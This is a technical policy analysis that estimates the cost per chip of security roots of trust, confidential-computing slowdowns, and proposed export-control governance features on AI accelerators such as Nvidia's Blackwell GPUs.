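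According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), more than 275 people have contributed to OpenTitan's code, and the project runs over 40,000 tests every night, covering more than 90% of the design's code and specified functions. Google doesn't say how much it spent, but testing on this scale shows why a mid-size chip company would hesitate to develop its own root of trust.

OpenTitan isn't yet a high-volume product. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* names two Dell models as the first laptops to contain it. In March 2026, Google expected to install the chip in its data centers later that year.

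Using the free design inside another chip also takes work. Ciani and colleagues built Earl Grey into a 7.28 mm² research SoC at 22 nm, where it took up more area than any other block. Its flash memory controller accounted for about 35% of that area. They had to add a bridge between two kinds of on-chip connection, a mailbox for requests from the main processor, and a circuit to move data in and out faster. They also left out OpenTitan's analog sensors and replaced its source of randomness with a simple pseudo-random generator. That is fine for a research chip, but a company selling the chip would have to supply the missing parts.

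### Caliptra

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to produce a root of trust that chip companies could build directly into data-center processors, GPUs and storage controllers. It was originally designed to do less than OpenTitan. It hashes the firmware that a chip loads and signs a report of the result with a key unique to that chip. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* explains that leaving out firmware updates and recovery kept the block small, and cites an engineer who put its area at "well under 1mm2" in a 7 nm class process, which is less than 0.125% of an 800 mm² processor.

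A later version, Caliptra 2.1, adds update and recovery functions, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and key management for encrypted storage drives. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), gives the size of the complete subsystem as 1,640,145 gates. Cryptographic circuits, the key store and the logic that moves keys make up about 62% of them. At four transistors per gate, the total is about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.012% of the 54 billion in the Nvidia GPU in Leef's slides. The count appears to cover logic only, so Caliptra's memories would add to it. Even if they made the block ten times larger, it would take up little more than a thousandth of the GPU.

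The block should also use very little power, although the published estimate looks optimistic. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, expects it to consume "mere Joules per year" because its processor is idle once the chip has started. But idle circuits still leak current, and a steady leak of one milliwatt would use about 31,500 joules a year. Even that is less than a current Nvidia GPU running a language model uses in a minute.

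AISS was meant to make each company's security design cheaper, while Caliptra's founders spread the one-off cost by sharing one design. Dominic Rizzo, chief executive of the security company ZeroRISC, argues in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Dominic Rizzo of Pavana and ZeroRISC on Expanding Access to Silicon Innovation* (2026) that companies keep solving the same problems, such as secure startup, at extra cost and with uneven results. He has a business interest in shared designs and gives no figures, but Caliptra's four founders, who compete with one another, evidently reached a similar conclusion.

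Caliptra's adopters also share its testing. Bryankel lists formal checks by outside firms and validation by the founders' engineers, and the project publishes the results with each release. In 2023, Microsoft also paid the consultancy NCC Group to assess an early version (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). Each adopter still has to place and wire the block in its own chip, which the specification doesn't cover. Bryankel describes adoption as broad but names no chips that contain Caliptra.

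### Confidential computing on data-center GPUs

A root of trust checks software as a chip starts. Confidential computing uses the root of trust's keys to protect a customer's work while it runs, mainly from the company that operates the machine. Intel and AMD sell processors that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the operator's software cannot read it. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the H100.

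Nvidia publishes little about how the protection works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments on an H100. The GPU contains several small RISC-V processors besides its computing units, and starts roughly as follows:

1. The first of these processors starts securely and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for a second one, which manages the GPU.
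2. The GPU and the customer's virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it.
3. A third processor, designed for confidential computing, sets aside a protected region of the GPU's memory.
4. It produces an attestation report. The key that signs the report belongs to a chain that leads back to an identity key Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture.
5. The customer checks the report before sending any data.

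From then on, the machine encrypts all data passing between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's computing units work on unencrypted data. The H100 also leaves its memory and the direct links between GPUs, called NVLink, unencrypted. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) therefore rate the H100's protection as weaker than that of processors. The newer B200 encrypts NVLink traffic.

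### Measured slowdown

Chrapek and colleagues ran language models on an H100 and lost 4–8% of throughput, the amount of text a GPU produces per second. The loss shrank with longer inputs and more requests per batch. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the later H200.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, measured larger throughput losses with two other models on a rented H100. They report gaps of 11.5% to 21.1%, calculated by dividing the lost throughput by the protected GPU's output. Divided by normal output, as in most studies, the loss is about 10% to 17%. Their method gives the extra capacity an operator must buy to produce the same output, and they suggest starting with 15–25%.

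Users in the test also waited 22–28% longer on average for the first word. If the reported time unit is correct, the normal wait was already more than four and a half minutes, which would mean that the server was badly overloaded and much of the extra wait came from a longer queue. The test also did not cover a full security setup, because Secure Boot, which checks the virtual machine's startup software, was turned off.

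*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is the most detailed study. They ran each job on the same machine with eight B200s, once with confidential computing and once without, and changed nothing else. The table converts their results to lost throughput.

| Job on the B200 | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, SGLang serving software as shipped | 34–39% |
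| One GPU, with patched software | About 1% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–19% |

Asad and Grunseid put the training overhead at 10–13%, but that range excludes one of their three configurations, which used a more compact number format and took 24% longer per step. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers believe the overhead is low. Their paired tests and unflattering results for unpatched software make the study more credible. They also cite Nvidia, which reports a similarly low overhead for running models on well-configured software but also has an interest in that result.

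Protected mode also disables the tools that engineers use to time code on the GPU, because precise timings could leak information. It reserves 700 MB of the B200's memory, about 0.4% of the total. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected virtual machine takes.

### Why moving data costs more than computing

Encryption happens only when data or commands move between chips. Multiplying two matrices inside the GPU takes the same time in either mode, so the slowdown depends on how often a job communicates between chips and how much data it sends.

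On a single GPU, commands are the main problem. The processor has to send one for each small program that it wants the GPU to run, and sending it takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid express the extra time as

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

In a test of this rule, a real server produced one token per step for each of eight requests. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. With about 185 commands per step, the rule predicts that protection adds 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured increase was 2.28. The step therefore took 50% longer, and throughput fell by a third. A larger batch gives the GPU more computing to do for each command, so the same 2.28 milliseconds is a smaller share of the step.

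Software can also bundle commands. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, protection made the same calculation only 4% longer. Without bundling, protection added about 20 microseconds per command, so 12 microseconds is closer to a minimum than an average.

The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the processor is still copying the previous one. In protected mode, the GPU had to wait for the encrypted copy, so it was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread in the serving software removed nearly all of the loss. A customer who benchmarks a GPU before installing this patch would therefore wrongly attribute the loss to the hardware.

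With several GPUs, software can't remove all of the loss. The B200's encrypted NVLink connections carry 10–18% less data per second, and a small message takes about 15 microseconds instead of four. The GPUs exchange large intermediate results after each layer while the model reads a prompt, but much less while it writes the answer one token at a time. The loss falls from 14% to about 3% as answers get longer, because reading the prompt takes up a smaller share of the total time. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss again, to 1.5%, and the four produced 94% as much text as the eight.

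Training slows down more because GPUs must constantly exchange results. But lower bandwidth can't fully explain the slowest training run. Losing 18% of the bandwidth makes a transfer take 22% longer, so even a step made up entirely of transfers would take only 22% longer, but this run's steps took 24% longer. Delays on small messages may account for the rest.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, show how much the number of transfers matters. In the method they studied, each GPU trains a full copy of the model on different data, and all of them then combine their corrections. If n GPUs combine their corrections in k separate rounds, the number of encryption and checking operations in each training step is

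4 × k × (n − 1)

An image-recognition model with five rounds on four GPUs requires 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 operations. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 142 rounds, requires 1,704. GPT-2 XL's training steps took almost 42 times as long with encryption. Grouping the same data into fewer, larger transfers reduced this to about three times.

These multiples don't measure how much Nvidia's security hardware slows training. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs' own computing units. The B200 has dedicated support for encrypted links, and Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU training runs took only 11–24% longer with protection. The two studies divided the work among GPUs differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to show that dedicated circuits reduce the slowdown.

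Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the clusters of thousands of GPUs that train the largest models. Protected mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for H100 machines with protection and 40 GB per second without it. Asad and Grunseid found the same block on the B200 but did not measure its effect. A new standard for connecting devices securely may restore the direct path, but until chipmakers support it, the eight-GPU results are of little use for estimating the slowdown in a large training run.

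A governance feature that occasionally signs a short statement would move almost no data and should not slow the chip noticeably. A feature that had to encrypt or inspect all traffic between GPUs would have the overheads described above and need far more circuitry than a root of trust has. OpenTitan's AES circuit takes 72 clock cycles to encrypt 16 bytes, so at one gigahertz it would encrypt about 0.2 GB per second. The four B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested exchanged about 8,000 GB per second.

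### What AI accelerators already contain

Nvidia's data-center GPUs already contain much of what AISS planned to put in its security engine. The table compares the security hardware Gu and colleagues describe in the H100 with what a governance feature might need.

| Possible need | H100 |
|---|---|
| An identity that software cannot copy | Identity key in fuses, readable by one security processor |
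| Firmware the owner cannot replace | Startup only with firmware that Nvidia has signed |
| A statement that an outsider can check | Signed attestation report |
| A private channel out of the chip | Encrypted sessions with the customer's virtual machine |
| Continued operation if the owner cuts off power or communication | Not promised |
| Resistance to someone who opens the package | Not promised |

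The H200 and B200 also support confidential computing. The older A100, which many data centers still use, does not. Buyers of current Nvidia GPUs already pay for a root of trust, so a cost estimate that included a new one would overstate the added cost. The extra cost of a location check, for example, would come from any circuits and firmware the chip still lacks, from verifying them, and from running a service to receive the chip's reports. Nvidia could add some of the missing functions through a firmware update, since the GPU accepts firmware that Nvidia signs.

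The public evidence is thinner for other makers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make up Caliptra's technical committee, and GPUs are among the devices it targets, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). This suggests that these companies plan to use Caliptra in their chips, but it doesn't show which chips already include it. Google also has an older security chip, Titan, which acts as the root of trust on servers, network equipment and other devices, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). Titan is a separate microcontroller, so placing one next to an accelerator supports a governance feature less well than a key inside the accelerator would, because the owner can separate the two.

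### Attacks and owners

Outside researchers have found weaknesses in much of this hardware. The research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested OpenTitan chips before Google deployed them widely. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* mentions "key security vulnerabilities" along with measures to harden the chip. Some of these measures will benefit only future tape-outs, so chips already in laptops can't receive them.

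Gu and colleagues list many flaws that researchers have found in the protected virtual machines of both AMD and Intel, which the companies had to fix with firmware updates. These flaws matter for GPUs because the customer's virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU and has full control over the GPU's settings, so someone who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to attack the GPU. Other researchers have shown that GPUs leak information through their emissions. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia. They think opening a modern GPU package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but Nvidia still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises with confidential computing.

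Every Nvidia H100 contains security processors, and the chip's sales show that buyers tolerate any area or power they use. Protected mode is different because it is optional. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure both rent out GPUs that support it, so their operators expect some demand, but the measurements above come from tests and don't show how many paying customers accept the slowdown.

Sales can't show that the protection would stop a chip's owner, because most of these products protect the owner's interests. Google advertises that OpenTitan lets a device's owner take control of the chip and decide when to update it, whereas a governance feature would have to withhold that control. Confidential computing is closer to a governance feature, since it is designed to protect against the machine's operator, who may have physical access to it. But cloud operators sell this protection and would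 lose customers by breaking it. They can also refuse to offer it, or switch the machine off, without violating any promise Nvidia makes.

A smuggler with a warehouse of restricted GPUs might find it worthwhile to ruin several chips to learn how to defeat the protection on the rest, and the identity key from a single chip would be enough to sign false reports in that chip's name. Cloud companies have little reason to try this, so the years H100s have spent in their data centers don't show how long the protection would last against a smuggler.

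## Cost per chip as production volume grows

A chipmaker considering a protection needs its cost in dollars per chip. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

extra cost per chip = N/V + c × A + p × L

The cost of protection per chip is N/V + Ac + Lp. N is the one-off cost of designing and verifying the protection, and V is the number of chips that share it. A is the area the protection adds in square millimeters, and c is the cost of a square millimeter of working silicon. L is the fraction of performance the buyer loses, and p is the chip's price. Making more chips reduces only N/V, each chip's share of the design and verification cost.

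A hypothetical 5 mm² security block on a Blackwell GPU, the generation Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, would be generously sized, since an engineer put Caliptra at well under 1 mm².

### The cost of a square millimeter

A foundry charges for whole wafers, so c depends on the wafer's price, the number of chips that fit on it and the yield (the share of those chips that work). The research institute Epoch AI has estimated what Nvidia pays to make a B200, an early Blackwell GPU. The B200 contains two dies (bare pieces of silicon) of about 800 mm² each. Epoch assumes that the foundry TSMC charges $17,000 for a 300 mm wafer and that 40–70% of the dies work, most likely 60%.

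A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a wafer, where d is the usable diameter and S the area of a die:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. With a usable diameter of 294 mm, a wafer holds about 84.9 − 23.1 = 61.8 dies of 800 mm². At a 60% yield, about 37 work, at $459 per working die. Two cost $917, close to the $900 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

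The table repeats the calculation for other wafer prices and yields. Its last row comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*, which calculates the cost of a small Apple phone chip.

| Die | Wafer price | Yield | Cost of a working die | Cost per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm², 4 nm | $17,000 | 70% | $393 | $0.49 |
| 800 mm², 4 nm | $17,000 | 60% | $459 | $0.57 |
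| 800 mm², 4 nm | $17,000 | 40% | $688 | $0.86 |
| 800 mm², 3 nm | $20,000 | 60% | $540 | $0.67 |
| 800 mm², 3 nm | $27,000 | 60% | $729 | $0.91 |
| 105 mm², 3 nm | $20,000 | 85% | $40 | $0.38 |

The large 3 nm die has two prices because reports disagree on the price of a 3 nm wafer. TrendForce cites one report of around $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that TSMC raised its prices in 2026, apparently by 5–10%, with different increases for different customers. Yield matters as much as wafer price. On the same 3 nm wafer, a square millimeter costs much less in a small die than in a large one, because a defect ruins less silicon.

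These averages understate the cost of making a large die larger. An 805 mm² die is slightly more likely to contain a defect than an 800 mm² die, and fewer fit on a wafer. If defects fall at random, the yield drops from 60% to 59.8% and the die's cost rises by $4.90, not the $2.90 the average suggests. Epoch's estimates imply that dies wasted in failed packaging add about a quarter to the cost of dies and memory. The 5 mm² block therefore costs about $6, or $1.20 per square millimeter.

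That is about 0.1% of the B200's production cost of $6,400, roughly half of which pays for memory.

### What a chip costs to design

Published design costs range from about $50 million to more than $10 billion, mostly because they include different things. The best-known figures come from the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 it put the cost of designing a 5 nm chip at $542 million, and Leef used a similar figure in his slides for DARPA. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a later IBS estimate for a fairly large 2 nm chip, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification.

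Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* explains why engineers distrust such numbers. Between 2014 and 2018, IBS cut its own estimate for a 16 or 14 nm chip from about $310 million to $106 million, and its estimate for 28 nm from about $85 million to $51 million. A comparable cut would lower the 5 nm estimate to around $280 million, but the two cuts differed in size. The smaller one would lower it to $325 million and the larger one to $185 million.

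The same article argues that no company has ever spent the published amounts, because no team starts from scratch, but it accepts them as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs. The 2 nm estimate has similar problems. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* says the estimate is for a company with no IP of its own, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* says it probably covers a whole family of chips.

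Smaller companies actually spend much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) mentions start-ups that created 7 nm chips for $50–75 million, including software and tape-out. The network-chip company Innovium raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021, so it had used about $257 million of investors' money by its third generation of chips, which it made at 7 nm.

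Nvidia is at the other extreme. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU architectures and designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. That sum covers far more than one chip.

All of these figures are for whole products, so the examples below assume that N for a single security block is $50 million. That would have paid for a start-up's entire 7 nm chip, and it is about a third of the verification budget in IBS's 2 nm estimate. A company that wrote a root of trust from scratch might spend that much, given that OpenTitan's RTL took about five years, but one that adapted Caliptra should spend far less.

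### From 50,000 chips to five million

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell GPUs. The table shows N/V with V set to the midpoint of that range and to three smaller volumes, and it includes a lower and a higher value of N. The Google and Amazon volumes come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

| Production run | Chips | N = $10 million | N = $50 million | N = $150 million |
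|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small accelerator company | 50,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Google's TPU v7, first quarter of 2026 | 310,000 | $32 | $161 | $484 |
| Amazon's Trainium2, 2025 | 1,085,000 | $9 | $46 | $138 |
| Nvidia's Blackwell | 4,750,000 | $2 | $11 | $32 |

Google will presumably make the TPU v7 for longer than a quarter, so its true design cost per chip should be lower. Even for Blackwell, a block that costs $50 million to design adds more design cost per chip than the $6 of silicon it occupies. The two costs would be equal at 8.3 million chips.

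The cost of lost performance can easily exceed the design and silicon costs. Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, and Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the version that Nvidia sells with its own processor. At $35,000 per GPU, a 1% slowdown costs $350. A slowdown of about 0.05% costs as much as the design and silicon together, and benchmarks of protected GPUs can hardly detect a difference that small. Confidential computing reduced training performance on eight B200s by 10–19%, which would cost a customer who trained constantly $3,500 to $6,650 per GPU.

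A customer who needs 1% more GPUs also needs 1% more servers, networking and electricity. Epoch cites estimates that a complete rack of 72 GPUs costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, which would raise the cost of a 1% slowdown to between $440 and $490 per GPU, excluding electricity.

If buyers make up for the slowdown by ordering 1% more GPUs, they pay Nvidia an extra $350 for each original GPU, and Nvidia spends about $64 making the extra hardware. Nvidia would bear the cost only if it had to lower its price or lost sales to a competitor. Buyers can order more only if Nvidia can make more. Epoch estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87% of TSMC's capacity for the packaging these chips need, but only about 10% of its advanced wafers. A security block uses wafer area, which is in less demand from AI chips, while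 a slower GPU wastes scarce memory and packaging.

### When the die can't grow

A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, at most 33 by 26 mm (858 mm²) according to a reader's comment on the blog bunnie studios. On a die already at that limit, a security block has to take space from something else. Blackwell's designers avoided the limit by joining two dies in one package.

If a 5 mm² security block displaces computing circuitry on the B200, it takes up 0.31% of the chip's 1,600 mm², and the lost performance is worth up to $109. On a GPU with the same price and a single 800 mm² die, the loss would be up to 0.63%, or $219. A 1 mm² block on the B200 would cost at most $22.

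The maker can therefore either enlarge the die or keep it the same size. Enlarging it adds $6 of silicon and keeps all the GPU's computing circuits. Keeping it the same size leaves the wafer cost unchanged but reduces the GPU's performance. Adding $6 to $109 would count the same 5 mm² twice.

A benchmark that switches a security feature on and off on the same GPU doesn't measure the performance lost by displacing other circuits, because those circuits are missing in both modes. That loss has to be added to the measured slowdown. A comparison between a GPU with the security block and an otherwise identical one without it already includes both losses.

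Blackwell's dies are about 58 mm² below the printing limit, so a small security block might still fit. But if $6 of silicon can hold computing circuits worth $109, Nvidia has a strong incentive to fill that space with them, and the security block would still displace some. For a chip whose speed is limited by its memory or power supply, $109 is too high an estimate of the block's cost, because losing a few computing circuits would barely slow the chip.

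### Respins and lost months

The formula treats N as a known sum, but a design can turn out to be faulty once the chip is made. Engineers then correct the design, order new masks and run more wafers. This is called a respin. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of a full set of masks at more than $1 million for 28 nm, more than $10 million for 7 nm and around $40 million for 3 nm. A respin usually needs only some of the masks and takes a few months. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had gone through 12 revisions by mid-2022 and was still not ready to ship in volume.

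Few designs now work the first time. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5% of respondents who work on custom chips had a project succeed in first silicon, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Of the 604 people surveyed, 320 worked on such projects, so 5% is at most about 16 people. The study also reports that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were late. Siemens EDA sells verification tools, but it says the survey doesn't establish why success has declined.

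Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) lists firmware, safety and security among the reported causes of respins, and points out that a block can be correct by itself and still fail in the finished system. Each chip company that uses a ready-made security block therefore has to repeat the integration tests, which limits the savings.

Since most chips need a respin anyway, a security bug found in the first silicon may cost little extra if engineers can fix it along with the other bugs. It is more expensive if it forces an additional respin or delays a chip that is otherwise finished. A complete new set of 3 nm masks would add about $8 per chip across 4.75 million GPUs, but $800 per chip across 50,000.

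Blackwell shows what a late correction can cost. In August 2024, Nvidia acknowledged that it had needed to change a mask to improve production yield, for reasons unrelated to security (Fortune, 2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia fixes Blackwell design issue* mentions reports of a delay of about three months, and SemiAnalysis analyst Dylan Patel gave Fierce Sensors a similar account. Nvidia also wrote down $908 million in one quarter, primarily for failed Blackwell parts, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. If the whole sum was for Blackwell, it came to $191 per GPU, or 18 times the assumed design cost of the security block.

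The write-down leaves out the lost sales. Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate for a delay of one month:

1. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $35,000 each, that is about 314,000 GPUs, or roughly 100,000 a month.
2. Each one earns Nvidia about $28,600 more than it costs to make.
3. During a delay, customers buy the older H200 instead. At $25,600, with a production cost of $3,480, it earns about $22,100.
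4. Nvidia therefore loses about $6,500 on each of 100,000 GPUs, or $650 million.

A one-month delay would therefore cost 13 times the $50 million design budget. A 2.6% chance of causing a three-month delay has an expected cost equal to that entire budget. The estimate assumes that customers would buy one older chip in place of each delayed one and that Nvidia could make enough of them. Nvidia did expect sales of its older GPUs to rise in the second half of that fiscal year. The loss could be larger if the following generation arrives on its original date, because the late chip would then lose a month from the end of its time on the market, when it may be selling several times as fast as at launch.

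For a company that releases a new GPU every year, the risk of delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of the silicon or the engineers' salaries. That risk is lower if the company includes the security block in the next generation's architecture from the start, because engineers then have a full design cycle to fix problems cheaply.

### Keys and support

Loading an identity and keys into each chip requires tester time and secure factory equipment, and the chipmaker has to keep the key service running for years. Leef's slides list these steps but give no prices.

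Support is another fixed cost that is spread across all the chips produced. Epoch estimates that a data-center GPU typically lasts three to six years. If 20 engineers maintain the security firmware for six years at $300,000 each per year, they cost $36 million. That is less than $8 per Blackwell GPU but $720 per chip in a run of 50,000. A company that uses the same firmware in several generations of chips can spread the cost further.

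A flaw in the hardware is worse, because firmware may not be able to correct it. An adviser to the security-chip start-up Cramium, who writes the blog bunnie studios, estimates that a flaw in chips whose firmware cannot be updated could cost their maker many tens of millions of dollars in recalls, replacements and legal damages.

Provisioning can recover part of its cost. According to Leef's slides, a manufacturer that enables features late in production can make one chip design and decide afterwards which products to sell it as. This reduces the risk of being left with the wrong stock.

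### What automation could lower

Most of the costs above arise outside the step from architecture to RTL that AISS set out to automate.

| Cost | Could AISS-style tools lower it? |
|---|---|
| Security architecture and RTL | Yes, this was the program's main target |
| Verification | Partly, if the blocks and the rules for combining them come already checked |
| Layout and masks | No |
| Price of silicon | No |
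| Area and slowdown | Indirectly, by finding a smaller or faster combination of protections |
| Respins and delay | Possibly, if the tools make fewer mistakes than people do |
| Keys and support | Only where several companies share the service |

Software and verification make up 65% of IBS's 2 nm estimate, and architecture, RTL, licensed blocks, layout and prototypes make up the other 35%. If the $50 million for a security block divides the same way, tools that eliminated all of those other costs would save less than $18 million. That is under $4 per Blackwell GPU, about 0.01% of its price, or $354 per chip in a run of 50,000. AISS would have automated only part of that work.

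Ready-made blocks can save more than the work of writing RTL, because their vendor has already done some of the verification. Brian Jeff of Arm told Semiconductor Engineering that one customer had saved 80 engineering years on a large SoC by starting from Arm's pre-integrated design. At $300,000 per engineer per year, that is $24 million. Arm sells the design, so this is presumably one of its best examples.

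If security work were delaying a chip, faster design would be worth far more to a company like Nvidia than cheaper design. Cutting a month from the schedule would save $650 million by the estimate above. However, large companies already reuse security blocks from one generation to the next, and their engineers work on the security subsystem alongside the rest of the chip, so saving time on security might not bring the launch forward at all.

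### A small chip

The balance reverses for a cheap chip. Suppose a company adds a security subsystem to a $5 chip, the price Bunnie studios uses for a mass-market secure element. Assume the design work costs $2 million and the subsystem takes up 0.76 mm², as CITADEL does at 45 nm. Older processes have much cheaper wafers, so say the silicon costs $0.10 per square millimeter. A 1% slowdown would reduce the chip's value by five cents.

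| Chips made | Design | Silicon | Slowdown | Total | Total if tools cut the design cost by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $20.00 | $0.08 | $0.05 | $20.13 | $2.13 |
| 1 million | $2.00 | $0.08 | $0.05 | $2.13 | $0.33 |
| 10 million | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.05 | $0.33 | $0.15 |

At 100,000 chips, security costs four times the chip's $5 selling price, and almost all of that is design cost. Mid-size companies and start-ups, which AISS was meant to help, are in this situation. A 90% cut in design cost would help them greatly, but security would still cost $2.13 per chip, so better tools alone would not persuade a company making 100,000 chips to add it. At ten million chips, the same cut saves 18 cents per chip.

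A small company can also choose an older process, which lowers the one-off cost but raises the cost of each chip. A set of masks costs less than $90,000 at 180 nm and more than $1 million at 28 nm. A reader of the bunnie studios blog argued for making a security chip at 180 nm. The blog's author replied that the chip would need nearly the whole printable area to do the same job, and imagined it selling for $200 instead of $5. If those prices reflect production costs, the older process saves about $910,000 on masks but adds $195 to the cost of each chip, so it is cheaper only for runs of fewer than about 4,700 chips.

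Silicon area was a small part of the cost of Cramium's own chip, planned for a 22 nm process. Bunnie studios expected the project to cost more than $20 million to tape out. Cramium had chosen a proven Arm processor, and the adviser persuaded it to add an open-source RISC-V one as well. The extra area was "basically a rounding error in cost". The company kept the Arm processor on every chip in case the new one had a fatal bug, since the whole $20 million was at risk.

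## Governance features proposed for AI chips and their estimated cost

Silicon would be a small part of a governance feature's cost on a large GPU, too. Engineering time, slowdown and the risk of delay matter more, and all three depend on how hard the owner will try to defeat the feature. Proposals therefore range from a firmware update to a sealed box around the whole accelerator.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for the think tank CNAS, describes the general idea. A secure mechanism in the chip, or in hardware attached to it, would enforce export policy directly, and a software update could change the policy later. Aarne and colleagues expected research and development to take 18 months to four years, followed by about four more years before enough of the chips in use had the mechanism. Work that began in January 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032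 and early 2035. Like most published estimates, this is expert judgment about time, and hardly anyone has estimated what a specific feature would cost.

### Location verification

The most developed proposal measures how long a GPU takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU signs the number with a key that never leaves the chip and sends it back.
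3. The server checks the signature and how much time has passed.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km between the server and the GPU. If a server in Singapore gets the GPU's answer after 12 milliseconds, the GPU is within 1,200 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber, or 17 over a radio link at the full speed of light. An owner who interferes with the network can only delay the answer, which makes the GPU look farther away.

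The check can rule places out, but it doesn't give the GPU's exact location. Indirect cable routes, routers and the time the GPU needs to sign all add delay, which matters little when the nearest forbidden country is far away. But a data center 150 km from the Chinese border would have to answer a server on its own premises within 1.5 milliseconds, which may be too little time for the signature. The check also fails if the owner extracts the key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore, for example, could then answer while the GPU runs in Shenzhen.

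Dorsey (2026) favors this method in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, and mentions demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Such demonstrations can show that an existing GPU answers quickly enough, but they provide little evidence of how well the key resists attack by an owner with a laboratory.

### Licenses that expire

With an expiring license, a GPU stops or slows down unless its owner keeps renewing permission to use it. A regulator signs a message that names the GPU and how long it may run, and the GPU checks the signature against a public key stored on the chip. The message also has to include a fresh random number from the GPU so that the owner can't reuse an old license. Researchers call the method offline licensing because the owner can bring the license to the machine as a file, so the GPU doesn't have to be online.

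*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. It estimates that existing AI chips could support the method within a year if they have three fairly common features. The chip must refuse firmware without the maker's signature and refuse to return to an older version that lacks the license check. It also needs protected memory that survives a power cut, to record how much of the license the owner has used. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. A regulator would need additional time to set up a licensing office.

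A firmware check runs in one place, so an attacker can remove a GPU's limits by making one processor skip one comparison. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each of which checks the license independently and stops an essential operation if the license is missing. If an attacker with laboratory equipment needs ten minutes to disable one block, disabling 5,000 would take about five weeks of continuous work, repeated for every GPU. The advantage disappears if all the blocks share a design flaw, and Infineon's certified library had such a flaw for 14 years.

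### Limits on links between chips

A "fixed set" restricts which GPUs can work together. Each GPU stores the identities of its approved partners, exchanges data with them at full speed, and communicates slowly with everything else. A buyer could run finished models on a small group of GPUs but couldn't combine thousands of them to train a new one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats fixed sets and offline licensing as worth pursuing now, because the more ambitious designs are still years away.

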